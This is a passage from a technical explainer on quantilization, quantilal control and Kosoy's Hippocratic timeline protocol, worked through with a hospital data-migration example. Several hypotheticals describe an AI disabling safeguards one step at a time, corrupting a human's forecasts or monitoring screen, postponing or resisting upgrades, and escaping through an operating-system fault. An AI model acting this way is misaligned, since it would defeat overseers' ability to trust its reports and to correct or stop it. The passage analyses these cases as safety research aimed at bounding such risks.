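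probability of the sequence ≤ (1/φ)^T × its baseline probability

Suppose the backup has six safeguards, and the engineer has a 10% chance of switching off each one as she comes to it. Any one of them is enough to protect the backup, but if all six are off, a routine clean-up wipes it. Working alone, she switches off all six once in a million times. A step-by-step quantilizer with φ at 20% can switch off each safeguard up to half the time, so it switches off all six up to 1.6% of the time, which is 15,625 times her risk. If the AI quantilizes the whole plan with the same φ, it switches off all six at most five times in a million.

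The step-by-step quantilizer reaches its limit if switching off a safeguard is always among the best-scoring fifth of her options. This is quite likely, because every safeguard slows the copying.

Deleting the backup directly takes only one command, so the ratio doesn't compound across steps. With φ at 10%, an AI that quantilizes each hour has at most a 33% chance of deleting the backup in a forty-hour week. One that quantilizes the whole week has at most a 39% chance, ten times the engineer's 3.9%. Both figures are far too high for a hospital, but that is because the week is long and the engineer sometimes makes mistakes.

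The step-by-step limit also depends on what counts as a step, which at a shared keyboard could be a single keystroke. Suppose a destructive command has thirty characters, and the engineer has a 50% chance of typing each character once she has typed the ones before it. Her chance of typing the whole command is less than one in a billion. An AI that quantilizes each keystroke with φ at 50% could be certain to type the command, even though it never makes any keystroke more than twice as likely as it is for her.

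A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* draws a similar distinction. The commenter considers quantilization safe when the result resembles a slightly lucky human, but warns that repeated quantilization steps may optimize much more strongly than one choice among long-term policies. Repeated steps could produce an AI that pursues its own purposes through human-looking actions. The six safeguards are an example of how this could happen, since each of the AI's actions would look fairly ordinary on its own.

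### Choosing among whole plans

A plan has to cover how the engineer would respond to events, so quantilizing plans means ranking complete policies by their expected score. Kosoy points out that this protects people even if the human might take any action when each is considered alone, because the human is so unlikely to take some sequences of actions that a quantilizer would almost never follow them.

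Carey describes the three simulated games in this way. Each "action" in the theory is an entire policy, and its score is the total over an episode of play. The general agent that Everitt and colleagues propose, whose policies draw reward from different sets of states, also makes a single choice. It picks each policy with a probability proportional to the number of states in its set. If each policy's states together supply an observed reward of at least δ, and at most *q* of the *N* states in all the sets are corrupt, then

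average true reward ≥ δ × (1 − q/N)

With δ at 0.9 and five corrupt states out of 100, the agent earns at least 0.855. The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula, because the agent makes only one random choice. But the formula uses the number of corrupt states rather than how often a person would enter them, so it doesn't account for the engineer's caution.

The AI can quantilize a whole week while choosing one action at a time. If the computer system responds predictably, the AI can consider at each step the weeks the engineer might still have, keep only those that would end among her best tenth, and choose each possible next action with the probability that she would take it in those weeks. This changes an action's probability by the same factor as the action changes her chance of finishing in the best tenth. That chance starts at 10% and can't exceed 100%, so over the week these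 factors multiply to at most ten.

This method can exceed the limit when chance events affect the result. If bad luck lowers the chance of a top week, the AI can raise it again by favouring high-scoring actions, so the total increase may be more than tenfold.

### Why whole plans gain so little

MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The bell-curve example gives one reason to expect this. The scores of the engineer's commands have a standard deviation of 5 points an hour. If we now assume that her hours are independent, good and bad luck mostly cancel out over forty hours, so her weekly total has a standard deviation of only about 32 points. Even her best weeks are not much better than an average one.

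| Rule | Points gained over the week | Largest increase in the probability of any sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilize each hour, φ = 10% | 351 | 10⁴⁰ times |
| Quantilize the whole week, φ = 10% | 55 | 10 times |
| Quantilize each hour, φ = 94.4% | 24 | 10 times |

To gain 351 points by quantilizing the whole week, the AI would need a φ of about 10⁻²⁸, which would make the ratio bound useless. In the last row, the hospital instead spreads a tenfold limit evenly over forty separate choices. The AI can then discard only the worst 5.6% of the engineer's options each hour, so it gains less than half as much as it does with the whole-week rule.

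For repeated games, Taylor assumes that the games are independent and that both the score and the hidden cost are sums over the games, so the harm done in one game doesn't depend on what happened in another. Quantilizing each game separately then gives the same guarantee as before. Each game's expected cost is at most 1/φ times the baseline's, so the total expected cost is at most 1/φ times the baseline's total.

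Suppose the engineer does hidden harm worth 100 records an hour, or 4,000 a week. With φ at 10%, an hourly quantilizer does expected harm worth at most 40,000 records over the week. A whole-week quantilizer has the same limit, but the hourly one gains over six times as many points. If harms add up across hours, quantilizing the whole week gives up most of the benefit without lowering the limit on expected harm.

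The six safeguards violate the assumption that harms add up. Switching off any five does no harm, so switching off the sixth is harmful only because the AI has already switched off the others. A useful rule for long plans would have to allow strong selection where harms do add up and still detect when the AI is approaching a state that the engineer almost never reaches.

### Quantilal control

In 2018 Kosoy developed a rule of this kind, called quantilal control, which limits how often the AI visits each state compared with how often the human does. It applies to a finite *Markov decision process*, a model with finitely many states and actions in which the current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. Unlike in independent games, a choice in this model can affect later options and dangers.

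Future rewards count for less, as in delegative reinforcement learning. We can picture this as the job continuing with probability γ after each hour and otherwise ending. The engineer's *visit frequency* B(s) is the probability that the engineer is in state *s* when the job ends, and Q(s) is the AI's.

Each state has a proxy score R(s) and a hidden penalty P(s), which can't be negative. The true value of a state is R(s) − ηP(s). Kosoy scales the penalty so that its average under the engineer's policy is at most 1. When she does the work, the score therefore overstates true value by at most η on average.

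An adversary chooses the penalty within that limit. Like the opponent in Taylor's theorem, the adversary does the most damage by putting it all on the state whose visit frequency the AI has raised by the largest factor, as Kosoy (2018) explains in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*. The AI therefore chooses the policy that maximizes

guaranteed value = sum of Q(s)R(s) − η × largest value of Q(s)/B(s)

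The first term is the AI's average score. The second is the largest amount of hidden harm it could be doing, by the same reasoning as for the ratio bound.

If the AI ever visits a state that the engineer never visits, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee. If it copies her, the ratio is 1 and the guaranteed value is her average score minus η. The best policy's guaranteed value is therefore at least that high.

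Kosoy uses the term *quantilal* for the policy that achieves the maximum. Its guaranteed value is a lower bound on the true value the hospital can expect if η is large enough, the harm depends only on the state, and the AI's model of the migration is correct. If the score also leaves out benefits, the bound holds only when the hospital doesn't count them as offsetting the harms.

When the AI can choose any visit frequencies, this rule reduces to ordinary quantilization, and the AI samples from the top fraction of the states the engineer visits. But the AI usually has to pass through some states to reach others, so it can't choose the frequencies freely and there is no simple top fraction to sample from.

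### A migration with three states

Suppose the migration has three states. In the first, the system copies slowly and the counter shows 4,000 records an hour. In the second, it copies fast and the counter shows 6,000. In the third, the backup is permanently gone and the counter shows 9,000. The job starts with slow copying and has a 10% chance of ending after each hour, so γ is 0.9.

In each hour before the backup is lost, the engineer has about a 21% chance of choosing fast copying for the next hour and about a 0.11% chance of deleting the backup. Otherwise she chooses slow copying. Because nobody can leave the third state, its visit frequency is simply the chance that the backup is gone by the end of the job, which is 1% for her. With η at 100 records an hour, we can compare four policies:

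| Policy | Slow | Fast | Backup gone | Average score | Largest ratio | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 80% | 19% | 1% | 4,430 | 1 | 4,330 |
| Always choose fast copying | 10% | 90% | 0% | 5,800 | 4.74 | 5,326 |
| Quantilal | 10% | 85.5% | 4.5% | 5,935 | 4.5 | 5,485 |
| Maximize the score | 10% | 0% | 90% | 8,500 | 90 | −500 |

No policy can bring slow copying below 10%, because the job may end before the AI has changed anything. The quantilal policy uses the fast and deleted states 4.5 times as much as the engineer does, by choosing at random each hour to copy fast (99.5% of the time) or delete the backup (about 0.5% of the time).

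Always copying fast would earn nearly as much and never lose the backup, but the quantilal policy, like ordinary quantilization, is meant for an AI that has not been told where the danger is. The quantilal policy is worth 5,485 records an hour whether the hidden harm comes from fast copying or from deletion, while always copying fast is worth 5,326 if the harm comes from fast copying.

η determines how far the AI departs from the engineer. The quantilal policy is the same for any η between 30 and 430 records an hour. Above 430 the AI should copy her exactly, and below 30 it should delete the backup at once. If all the hidden harm comes from deletion, an η of 430 means each hour without the backup is 43,000 records worse than the counter shows. A hospital would probably consider the loss even greater, in which case the AI should copy the engineer exactly.

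The same method can handle the six safeguards, as long as the state records how many are off. The engineer rarely reaches the state with all six off, and the largest ratio limits how much more often the AI does. If the state records only the speed of copying, the penalty can't depend on the safeguards, so the guarantee doesn't cover the danger of turning all six off.

Quantilal control also lets the AI take actions that the engineer would never take, such as running a script she would never write, provided that they leave the system in states she often reaches. This makes the rule more useful than imitating her with better luck, but the rule also depends more on how the states are described. The hospital can include the latest command in the state if it wants to limit commands as well.

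### Finding the policy

Kosoy proved that there is always a quantilal policy that depends only on the current state and the time. With the discounting used here, there is one that depends only on the state, which is called a *stationary* policy. To see why the AI can ignore the past, suppose it sometimes copies fast and sometimes slowly from the same state, depending on what happened earlier. It could choose between them at random with the same overall frequencies. This wouldn't change its visit frequencies, and the guaranteed value depends only on those.

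An ordinary maximizer also needs only a stationary policy, but that policy never needs to be random, while a quantilal policy sometimes does. In the hospital example, the best policy without randomness is to always choose fast copying, which guarantees 159 fewer records an hour than the best policy with randomness. The starting state also matters more for a quantilal policy than for a maximizer, because it affects how often the engineer visits each of the other states.

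Kosoy first showed that a computer can approximate a quantilal policy to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy's second proof finds an exact policy by *linear programming*, a standard method for maximizing a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums of them.

The unknowns are the guaranteed value G and, for every state and action, the frequency *x* with which the AI is in that state and takes that action. The program finds the largest G that meets these conditions:

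1. The frequencies are never negative, and they add up to 1.
2. The frequency of each state equals γ times the frequency with which the AI moves into it or remains there, plus 1−γ if the job starts there.
3. States that the engineer never visits have a frequency of zero.
4. For every state she does visit, G is at most the AI's average score minus η × Q(s)/B(s).

The fourth condition must hold for every state, so the state with the largest ratio sets the limit. The AI recovers the policy by dividing each action's frequency by the total for its state. In our example, the AI deletes the backup with an overall frequency of 0.5%, and the second condition gives 0.9 × (4.5% + 0.5%) = 4.5% for the state in which the backup is gone.

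Limiting the AI's deviation therefore doesn't make planning fundamentally harder than maximizing the score. The result is less encouraging for real systems, because the size of the problem includes the number of states. A computer system with only fifty on-off settings has about 10¹⁵ states, too many to list. The method also requires exact knowledge of how the world responds and how often the engineer visits each state.

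Kosoy also proved that the guaranteed value changes continuously with γ and η, and that it approaches a limit as γ approaches 1 if the baseline policy is stationary. For a maximizer, a single policy is optimal for all γ close enough to 1, whereas a quantilal policy may keep changing as γ approaches 1.

A limit alone does not ensure safety over long periods, because the engineer's own risk also grows. With the same hourly risk, her chance of losing the backup by the end of the job is 1% for a ten-hour horizon, 10% for a hundred hours and 53% for a thousand. An AI that may visit any state 4.5 times as often as she does has no guarantee against this trap once the horizon passes about 255 hours. The hospital could set a stricter limit, but no limit can guarantee a risk lower than hers.

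### The planned merger with delegation

In 2018 Kosoy expected to extend quantilal control to an AI that doesn't know in advance how the world works. Kosoy thought it could then help against traps as well as bad scores, provided people knew beforehand that the baseline policy had a small probability of falling into a trap.

The next step was to merge this with delegative reinforcement learning. The advisor's behaviour would serve as the baseline, and the AI would learn it while working. The advisor would no longer have to be perfectly safe, so the guarantee would apply to our engineer, but it would be weaker in two ways. Regret would be measured relative to the quantilal policy instead of the best possible one, and the bound on it would include an extra term proportional to the rate at which the advisor falls into traps.

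Kosoy later described the merged AI as an improved version of the advisor that does what the advisor would do on her best day. Its policy could move only a limited distance from the advisor's, but it would have no fixed list of permitted actions. To deal with complicated plans, Kosoy imagined the advisor explaining each one in a diary before acting. An AI held close to the advisor's policy would have to do the same, using explanations that the advisor might have written. Kosoy conceded that this is not enough to prevent manipulation, because the AI could write down every argument for a plan and leave out those against it.

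No one seems to have completed the merger. Kosoy's 2019 paper on delegation still requires an advisor who never takes an unsafe action, and it measures regret against the best possible policy. Kosoy has said that the result extends easily to an advisor who takes unsafe actions with a small probability, as long as this is much lower than the advisor's probability of taking an optimal action. At that point, Kosoy had worked out the details only for an advisor who never takes an unsafe action.

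Kosoy did have a result with a fallible advisor in a related setting, where the AI learns its goal from the advisor's choices, but it is much weaker than a ratio bound. If the advisor's chance of an unsafe action at each step is about e^(−β), the AI's chance of taking one over a horizon of H steps is at most roughly H^(2/3)/β. Keeping the AI's risk to 1% over a thousand steps would take a β of about 10,000, so the advisor's risk at each step would have to be about e^(−10,000), which is far lower than any person's.

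Even a completed merger would need a baseline that is fairly safe over the whole plan. Kosoy has speculated that humanity avoids most traps because it lives in a favourable environment, where a single person or small group can rarely do something that ruins everyone. A critic replied that people also avoid traps by thinking ahead, citing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Kosoy answered that people acted on those chemicals only after some of the damage was visible. On either view, a good record in familiar conditions is weak evidence that human behaviour will be a safe baseline once an AI gives people new powers.

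Kosoy's later work on delegation avoids compounding in a different way, by scoring each short period of AI control with the human's forecasts of eventual success.

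## Proving that taking control for a period beats delegating

A quantilizer may be up to 1/φ times as dangerous as the engineer, so the hospital needs some assurance that the gain is worth the added risk. In March 2021, Kosoy proposed a standard for such an AI and outlined a way to meet it. Before taking the controls for an hour, the AI would have to prove that doing so makes the migration more likely to succeed than delegating would.

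### The Hippocratic principle

Under the *Hippocratic principle*, an AI should not make things worse, in expectation by the user's beliefs, than leaving the user to handle them alone. Kosoy's formula requires that, for every event T that could end the comparison,

average over υ of max(0, V_user − V_AI) ≤ δ

- υ is a "universe", meaning one complete hypothesis about how the world responds to actions, how the user behaves and what she values. The average weights each universe by the probability the AI gives it at the start.
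- T might be the end of the week, or the moment when somebody switches the AI off. It has to be certain to happen eventually, whatever the user and the AI do.
- V_user is how good the user can expect the situation to be just after T, by her own standards, if she works alone in that universe.
- V_AI is the same expectation if the AI decides when to act and when to delegate.
- δ is a small tolerance.

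Taking the maximum with zero prevents gains in one universe from offsetting losses in another. Suppose the AI thinks two universes are equally likely, and its plan would raise the migration's chance of success by 10 percentage points in one and lower it by 4 in the other. The plan gains 3 points on average, but the formula counts only the loss, which averages 2 points, so the AI has to drop the plan if δ is 1 point. Within a single universe, good and bad luck offset each other, so the AI may gamble if it knows the odds well enough.

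The condition covers every T, so the AI can't do damage now and rely on repairing it later, because somebody might switch it off in between. It can still do work whose benefits come later, if the user would consider the situation no worse in the meantime.

Kosoy's motivation is that someone who has a Hippocratic AI loses nothing by running it instead of continuing to think about better designs. Continuing to think is one of the things the user could do if left alone, so by the Hippocratic principle, running the AI is at least as good, judged by her own beliefs. The argument only helps someone who has good grounds for thinking that the AI satisfies the principle.

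The principle resembles *non-obstruction*, an earlier idea that turning an AI on should not leave people less able to achieve any of the goals they might have. The researcher who proposed it noted that Kosoy's version uses the human's beliefs instead of the AI's. Kosoy replied that a Hippocratic AI has to be non-obstructive at every moment, meaning that keeping it on must never be worse than turning it off, for any goals and beliefs the user could plausibly have, given what the AI knows.

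An AI that always delegates satisfies the principle trivially, because V_user and V_AI are then equal in every universe. Kosoy therefore uses the principle as a constraint. Among the policies that satisfy it, the AI should choose the one with the highest expected value by the user's goals, which it has to estimate. This is only worth doing if some policy that satisfies the constraint does better than always delegating.

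### The timeline protocol

To show that such a policy exists, Kosoy outlined a protocol called Hippocratic timeline-driven learning for tasks that either succeed or fail, such as building a defence against malign AI. In the hospital's case, suppose the old records system shuts down in twelve weeks, and the migration succeeds if every record has moved by then and nothing is lost.

The engineer regularly gives a *timeline report*, which states her probabilities of having succeeded and of having failed by each future time if she goes on without the AI. Hers might look like this:

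| By the end of | Succeeded | Failed | Still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next hour | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| The next week | 0% | 3.9% | 96.1% |
| The twelve weeks | 30% | 70% | 0% |

She will probably fail, but probably not soon. About 38 percentage points of her final 70% chance of failure come from her hourly risk of deleting the backup, and the rest come from missing the deadline.

The protocol then works as follows:

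1. At first, the AI mostly delegates. By watching, it learns what the engineer tends to do in each situation and how her forecasts change afterwards.
2. Before each short period, such as an hour, the AI considers what she might do in that hour. It quantilizes over these courses of action, scoring each by the chance of eventual success that she would report at the end.
3. If the AI can prove that this would improve the migration's chance of success, it takes the controls. Otherwise it delegates.
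4. When the hour is over, the AI hands back the controls. The engineer makes a new report, and the AI considers another hour.

Kosoy calls the period of AI control a *manoeuvre*. A series of them is meant to bend the user's path gradually toward success.

In the first step, the AI learns to predict what the engineer will do and what she will report. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* points out that these are two ordinary prediction problems, because the AI soon finds out what she did and what she reported. It may come to predict her later forecasts better than she can. Suppose she runs a trial conversion before a large batch only one time in ten, and her forecast nearly always improves afterwards. An AI that notices this pattern can run the trial more often, though she may not have noticed it herself.

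The forecast is still a proxy score, and an AI that maximized it could go badly wrong. In Byrnes's example, an action leads the human to eat a cannabis brownie, which makes her much more optimistic about her task and much less likely to succeed at it. The AI might choose the action because it knows the brownie will have this effect. At the hospital, a command might make the monitoring screen show that all the records have arrived safely, whether or not they have. Kosoy counts such corruption as failing the task, so the engineer's stated chance of failing in the next hour has to include it. Quantilization then limits how much more likely the AI can make such failures.

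Unlike delegative reinforcement learning, the protocol doesn't need an advisor who never enters a trap. Kosoy's stated method for this work is to start with strong simplifying assumptions about the human and then relax them.

### Reconstructing the proof

Kosoy says the AI can use the engineer's reported chance of failing soon to find settings at which quantilization is guaranteed to improve things in expectation. The outline doesn't include the proof. The following reconstruction uses only the ratio bound and the rule that every trap counts as failure.

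Let R be the chance of eventual success that the engineer reports at the end of the hour. Let S be the true chance of eventual success if she works alone from then on. If nobody has entered a trap, we assume that R and S are equal. If somebody has, S is zero and R could be anything from 0% to 100%. Let ε be the engineer's chance of entering a trap during the hour if she has the controls.

**The engineer has the controls.** False reports can only make her prospects look better than they are, so

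average S ≤ average R

**The AI has the controls.** A false report can overstate the chance of success by at most 100 points, and the ratio bound limits how often this happens, so

average S ≥ average R − ε/φ

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

true gain ≥ (average R under the AI − average R under the engineer) − ε/φ

Taking control raises the true chance of success if the expected forecast is higher under the AI than under the engineer by more than ε/φ. The AI can check this before taking control, because it has predictions for both forecasts and the engineer has told it ε.

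Suppose φ is 20%, and the AI expects her to report a 33% chance of success after an hour of its work and 30% after an hour of her own.

| Engineer's chance of a trap in the hour | Highest chance under the AI | Proven gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5 points |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.5 points |
| 1% | 5% | None |

In the last row, the AI's work might still raise the true chance to 33%, but it might also lower it to 28%. The AI has to delegate because it can't rule out the decrease. The break-even point is a trap risk of 0.6%.

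The AI can also look for the φ at which it can prove the largest gain. If the forecasts that might follow from the engineer's hour are normally distributed, a 3-point rise at a φ of 20% implies a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. With a trap risk of 0.1%, the best φ is then about 10%, at which the AI can prove a gain of 2.8 points. How much the forecasts vary and how soon the engineer expects trouble determine φ, so nobody has to set it by hand.

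*My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* illustrates a manoeuvre with best-of-n sampling. The human's chance of entering a trap in the next hour is at most 1%. The AI draws five samples from her policy for the hour and carries out the one it expects to leave her most optimistic. The chance of a trap is now at most 5%, and in the other 95% or more of cases the AI probably does something much better than she would have. By the inequality, the AI takes over only if her expected forecast rises by more than 5 points. A rise from 30% to 36% would prove a gain of at least 1 point.

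Byrnes describes such a system as no more dangerous than the human working without it. This is true of the overall chance of failure, but in this example the AI may be five times as likely as the human to enter a trap within the hour.

### What the proof takes for granted

The reconstruction needs all of these premises:

1. The task either succeeds or fails, and every trap, including corruption, counts as failure.
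2. The engineer is not corrupted when the hour begins, and her true chance of entering a trap in the next hour is no higher than her stated chance of failing in it.
3. If nobody enters a trap, her forecast at the end of the hour is accurate in whatever situation the AI has brought about. Accuracy on average over the situations she would reach herself is not enough, because the AI selects for high forecasts.
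4. The AI correctly predicts both what she would do and what she would report. If it knows only a limit on its errors, it has to subtract them from the gain.
5. The AI quantilizes over her behaviour for the whole hour, and each command has the same effect whoever types it.
6. The AI returns the controls when the hour ends, because her forecast describes what happens if she then works alone. A further manoeuvre does no harm to the argument if it passes the same test.
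7. The AI affects the world only through the keyboard. A program might instead exploit a fault in its operating system to send messages over the internet, and no bound on keyboard commands covers that.

For the last premise, Kosoy has suggested running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. According to *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, this would solve the problem in principle but is extremely inefficient.

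The inequality also applies to a single universe, but the AI doesn't know which universe it is in. It can handle this by taking control only if the inequality holds in all universes except a set with total probability at most δ. In those exceptions, the chance of success can fall by at most 100 percentage points, so the average shortfall is at most δ, as the Hippocratic principle requires.

The inequality doesn't prove the principle for every T, because it covers only the end of the hour. If somebody switches the AI off when it has half rebuilt the database, the engineer may be worse off than if she had kept control. Shorter manoeuvres reduce the damage an interruption could do, but they don't eliminate it.

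### Why the period has to be short

Byrnes first explained the protocol in a comment on Kosoy's proposal, where the human gave herself a 99% chance of eventual success. Kosoy answered that this was about right, but people usually want an AI's help with tasks they expect to fail at. Byrnes later marked the comment as not quite right and linked to a better version. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* starts from a 99% chance of not failing within the next hour, which a person can honestly report even when the whole task looks hopeless.

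The change matters because many apparent successes might be false. Suppose the AI quantilized the engineer's entire twelve weeks with φ at 20%, preferring projects that end with her reporting success. It knows that she fails 70% of the time, but not how often she fails and falsely reports success. If a fifth of all her possible projects ended that way, and these produced the most favorable reports, the AI might choose only from them, and the true chance of success would fall from 30% to zero.

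The inequality can't prove anything about the whole task, whatever φ is. Her reported chance could rise by at most 70 points, from 30% to 100%. Since ε is now her chance of failing at any time, it is also 70%, and ε/φ can't be less than that.

For a single hour, ε is only 0.1%. The AI can do something in that hour that the engineer would do only occasionally, then let her continue as usual. If she reports a better outlook afterwards, there is at most a 0.5% chance that she is corrupted or that some other trap has been triggered, so the improvement is probably real.

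The same calculation shows how the length of a manoeuvre affects the gain. If the changes in her forecast from hour to hour are independent and normally distributed, the spread of possible forecasts grows with the square root of the time, while her trap risk grows almost in proportion to it. With φ at 20%:

| Length of one manoeuvre | Expected rise in her forecast | Highest trap risk | Proven gain |
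|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.0 points | 0.5% | 2.5 points |
| 4 hours | 6.0 points | 2.0% | 4.0 points |
| 9 hours | 9.0 points | 4.5% | 4.5 points |
| 40 hours | 19.0 points | 19.6% | None |

The AI could prove a gain of about 22 points from nine separate one-hour manoeuvres, far more than from one nine-hour manoeuvre. But the AI can't shorten the period indefinitely. A single keystroke hardly changes anyone's forecast, so even a tiny error in the AI's predictions would outweigh the gain.

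The method therefore suits a world that is safe from hour to hour but dangerous over months or years. Kosoy described the world this way in an earlier proposal, and wondered whether we should expect the same of any world that agents have inhabited for a long time. In an emergency, the world isn't safe even in the short term. If the disk with the hospital's backup had a 5% chance of failing in the next hour, the inequality would require a rise of more than 25 points before the AI could help.

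### How risk adds up over many manoeuvres

After *n* manoeuvres, the chance of having entered a trap is at most *n* times ε/φ. If ε is 0.1% and φ is 20%, forty one-hour manoeuvres carry a risk of up to 18%, compared with 3.9% if the engineer works those forty hours alone.

Before each manoeuvre, the AI subtracts ε/φ from the benefits to account for this risk. Whenever it can't prove a gain, it delegates, which leaves the expected chance of success unchanged. So the expected chance of eventual success never falls from one hour to the next.

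Suppose each manoeuvre raises the engineer's expected forecast by 1 point, which proves a gain of half a point. Forty manoeuvres would add 20 points if the AI never entered a trap. But a manoeuvre achieves nothing once a trap has closed, so the guaranteed total is about 18 points, and the chance that the migration succeeds rises from 30% to at least 48%.

Some hospitals would still refuse this arrangement because it could raise the chance of losing the backup. That chance is 38% if the engineer works alone for all twelve weeks, but it could be as high as 47% if she works alone for eleven weeks after a week of manoeuvres, even though the migration as a whole becomes more likely to succeed. The protocol treats a missed deadline and a lost backup as equally bad, but most hospitals would much rather miss the deadline.

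Kosoy assumes two outcomes only for simplicity, and the Hippocratic principle allows any scale of value. Suppose success is worth 1, a missed deadline 0 and a lost backup −4. A false report can then overstate the value by 5 instead of 1, so the AI has to subtract 5ε/φ. With the same ε and φ, the AI can prove a gain of only 0.005 from a rise of 0.03 in her reported expected value. The hospital would therefore get fewer manoeuvres, all of which it could accept.

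### Does repetition bring back the compounding problem?

A commenter on Kosoy's proposal worried about a powerful AI with the goal of turning off the stars. No single action does this, and people would forbid anything that looked frightening. But the AI could rate every small action by how well it advances that goal and choose ones that wouldn't alarm people. The commenter thought this was why repeated quantilization has much worse bounds than quantilizing a whole plan.

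Kosoy replied that in each manoeuvre the AI selects only for the user's evaluation at the end of that manoeuvre, and has no long-term goal that it approaches in small, human-looking steps. The commenter accepted this and withdrew the story, but added that the method then relies heavily on the user's estimates.

The backup with six safeguards shows how the reports help. The AI could switch off one safeguard in each of several manoeuvres, until only one is left. If the engineer would reach the last safeguard in the next hour, a calibrated report has to include her 10% chance of switching it off. With φ at 20%, the bound is then 50%, so the AI would need a rise of more than 50 points to take the controls again.

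The AI can still be thousands of times more likely than the engineer to take an unlikely sequence of actions. The hospital is protected because she forecasts a higher risk before the sequence is complete. To do that, she has to know that the safeguards are off. If the system doesn't show whether they are on, she may go on reporting a risk of 0.1%.

### Good moves that look bad

The same commenter had a more basic doubt about the Hippocratic principle, which seems to require steady progress through situations that people recognize as good. That would rule out routes that look strange or frightening, yet chess programs beat people partly by playing moves that many people consider bad.

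An engine might still beat everyone in a group of players while making only moves the group recognizes as good. But the players could approve of a move for the wrong reason and learn later why it worked. The commenter suspected that this is true of a large share of the best chess moves, so quantilization would not make such misjudgements rare.

Kosoy's answer starts with the decision to run the AI. A rational person makes that decision based on her own beliefs, so she needs some reason to trust an agent smarter than she is. One possible reason is that she is good at judging solutions but bad at finding them. Kosoy considers this reason inadequate because people sometimes judge badly too, and an AI that infers people's goals from their actions has to assume that they are fairly good at finding ways to achieve them.

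Kosoy prefers to say that the AI has access to information that the person lacks, including the results of long computations. A chess player who knows that a move came from an exhaustive search of every continuation will take that into account and judge the move to be good, even if she can't see why it is. The commenter agreed that this was a better model, but still wouldn't want an AI to rely on it when inferring a person's values.

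In a chess game under the protocol, the AI would repeatedly look for a short sequence of moves leading to a position that the player considers good but would need luck to reach on her own. Kosoy expects the AI to play much better than the player but worse than an engine that only tries to win. The AI might therefore lose to an unconstrained rival, though Kosoy thinks it might be good enough. This is a serious weakness if Kosoy's example task, defending against malign AI, involves competing directly with such a rival.

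A longer manoeuvre lets the AI make things look worse for a while, because only the report at the end affects its score. Suppose the best plan for the migration is to take the database apart for two working days and rebuild it. The engineer's forecast would drop on the first day and recover on the second. An AI working in one-hour manoeuvres would not start this plan. A sixteen-hour manoeuvre would allow it, but her trap risk over that time is about 1.6%, so with φ at 20% her forecast would have to end up more than 8 points higher than if she had worked alone. The protocol can therefore allow a temporary setback if the eventual improvement is large and she can recognize it soon afterwards.

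### Would the AI resist being changed?

An AI is *corrigible* if it doesn't resist its designers' attempts to modify it. According to Kosoy, the usual reason for wanting this leads to a paradox. Designers want to be able to modify an AI because they may have given it the wrong goals, but then they may also have made mistakes in making it corrigible. Corrigibility therefore only makes sense once they have said which parts of the design they assume to be right.

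The Hippocratic principle assumes that the AI has some reliable information about the user's behaviour and preferences. This information may be incomplete, so the user might want to upgrade the AI later. Kosoy argues that the AI will not resist a beneficial upgrade. The principle forbids resistance unless the AI can conclude with high confidence that resisting is harmless, and reliable information can't support that conclusion when the upgrade would help.

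To block an upgrade under the timeline protocol, the AI would need a course of action that stays close to what the engineer might do and ends with her giving a favourable report. Kosoy thinks such a course is unlikely to exist, but that depends on the engineer. If she postpones software updates half the time and feels no worse about the migration afterwards, a quantilizer could postpone them every time.

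Another participant suggested that people interested in corrigibility instead expect to build an AI somewhat below human ability, without knowing what goals to give it, and to study it while they work that out. Kosoy doubted that this was the original motivation, and considers corrigibility neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An AI could in theory be right to resist a change, though in practice resistance would be an enormous warning sign. A corrigible AI could also cause a catastrophe before anyone noticed that it needed changing. Kosoy thinks corrigibility should provide a margin for error, and wants designers to specify how large that margin is and which errors it covers.

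In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes is suspicious of arguments like this, which start from a proof that an AI performs well by some formal standard and conclude that it won't seize control of its own off-switch. He can't identify a flaw but finds the argument too easy. Kosoy compares it to cryptography, where a theorem can protect a protocol against every possible attack without listing the attacks, if certain mathematical assumptions hold. The comparison explains how a short argument can rule out many kinds of misbehaviour. However, Kosoy says that cryptographers are highly confident in their assumptions, and nobody has comparable grounds for trusting a tired engineer's forecasts.

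Kosoy proposes a partial safeguard for the case where the assumptions are wrong, as part of a different scheme in which the AI learns by asking the user questions. The AI gives a small initial probability to a universe in which all its other assumptions are false and it should shut down at once. If it ever thinks the user, while uncorrupted, would be likely enough to confirm that this universe is the true one, it shuts down without waiting to be told. Kosoy acknowledges that the safeguard fails if the user would confirm this only after a catastrophe, and regards it as a way to strengthen a system that is already nearly safe.

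### Quantilization as a feasibility proof

One reader asked Kosoy whether sampling from the user's policy is too limiting, since the AI can only do things the user might do. Kosoy answered that it obviously is limiting, but that safety requires this. The reader also asked whether φ needs to be more than about twice ε, the chance of corruption. Kosoy recommended much more than twice, because a φ of exactly twice ε would still allow a 50% chance of corruption.

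These limits apply to quantilization but not to the AI that Kosoy specified, which maximizes the user's expected value and may use any policy that satisfies the Hippocratic principle. Under the premises above, timeline-driven quantilization satisfies the principle and does better than always delegating. The best permitted policy must do at least as well, and it might be very different from a quantilizer.

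Kosoy suggests that a better strategy could use stronger assumptions about the user, such as that she is roughly rational. The AI could then infer what she is trying to do and pursue it in ways she would never have thought of. If the engineer keeps checking old batches for damaged files, the AI might conclude that she wants the records intact and write a program that checks all of them. A quantilizer could never do this if she has no chance of writing such a program herself. But the proof that the program helps would then depend on the assumptions about her behaviour being right, as well as on the world responding as the AI expects.

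Another reader proposed a more modest use of the principle, in which an AI shadows a physician. It predicts what a good physician would decide for each patient and how each decision would turn out. When it is confident that the physician's actual decision will lead to a much worse result, it calls for a second opinion. A false alarm takes up only another doctor's time, so the AI needs much less proof than it would need to take over the treatment. The reader expected that hospitals would eventually let the AI make the decisions and ask for a second opinion only when it was unsure. It would then need a guarantee about rare disasters, which its record on ordinary cases could not provide.

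## When the human or the model of the human is miscalibrated

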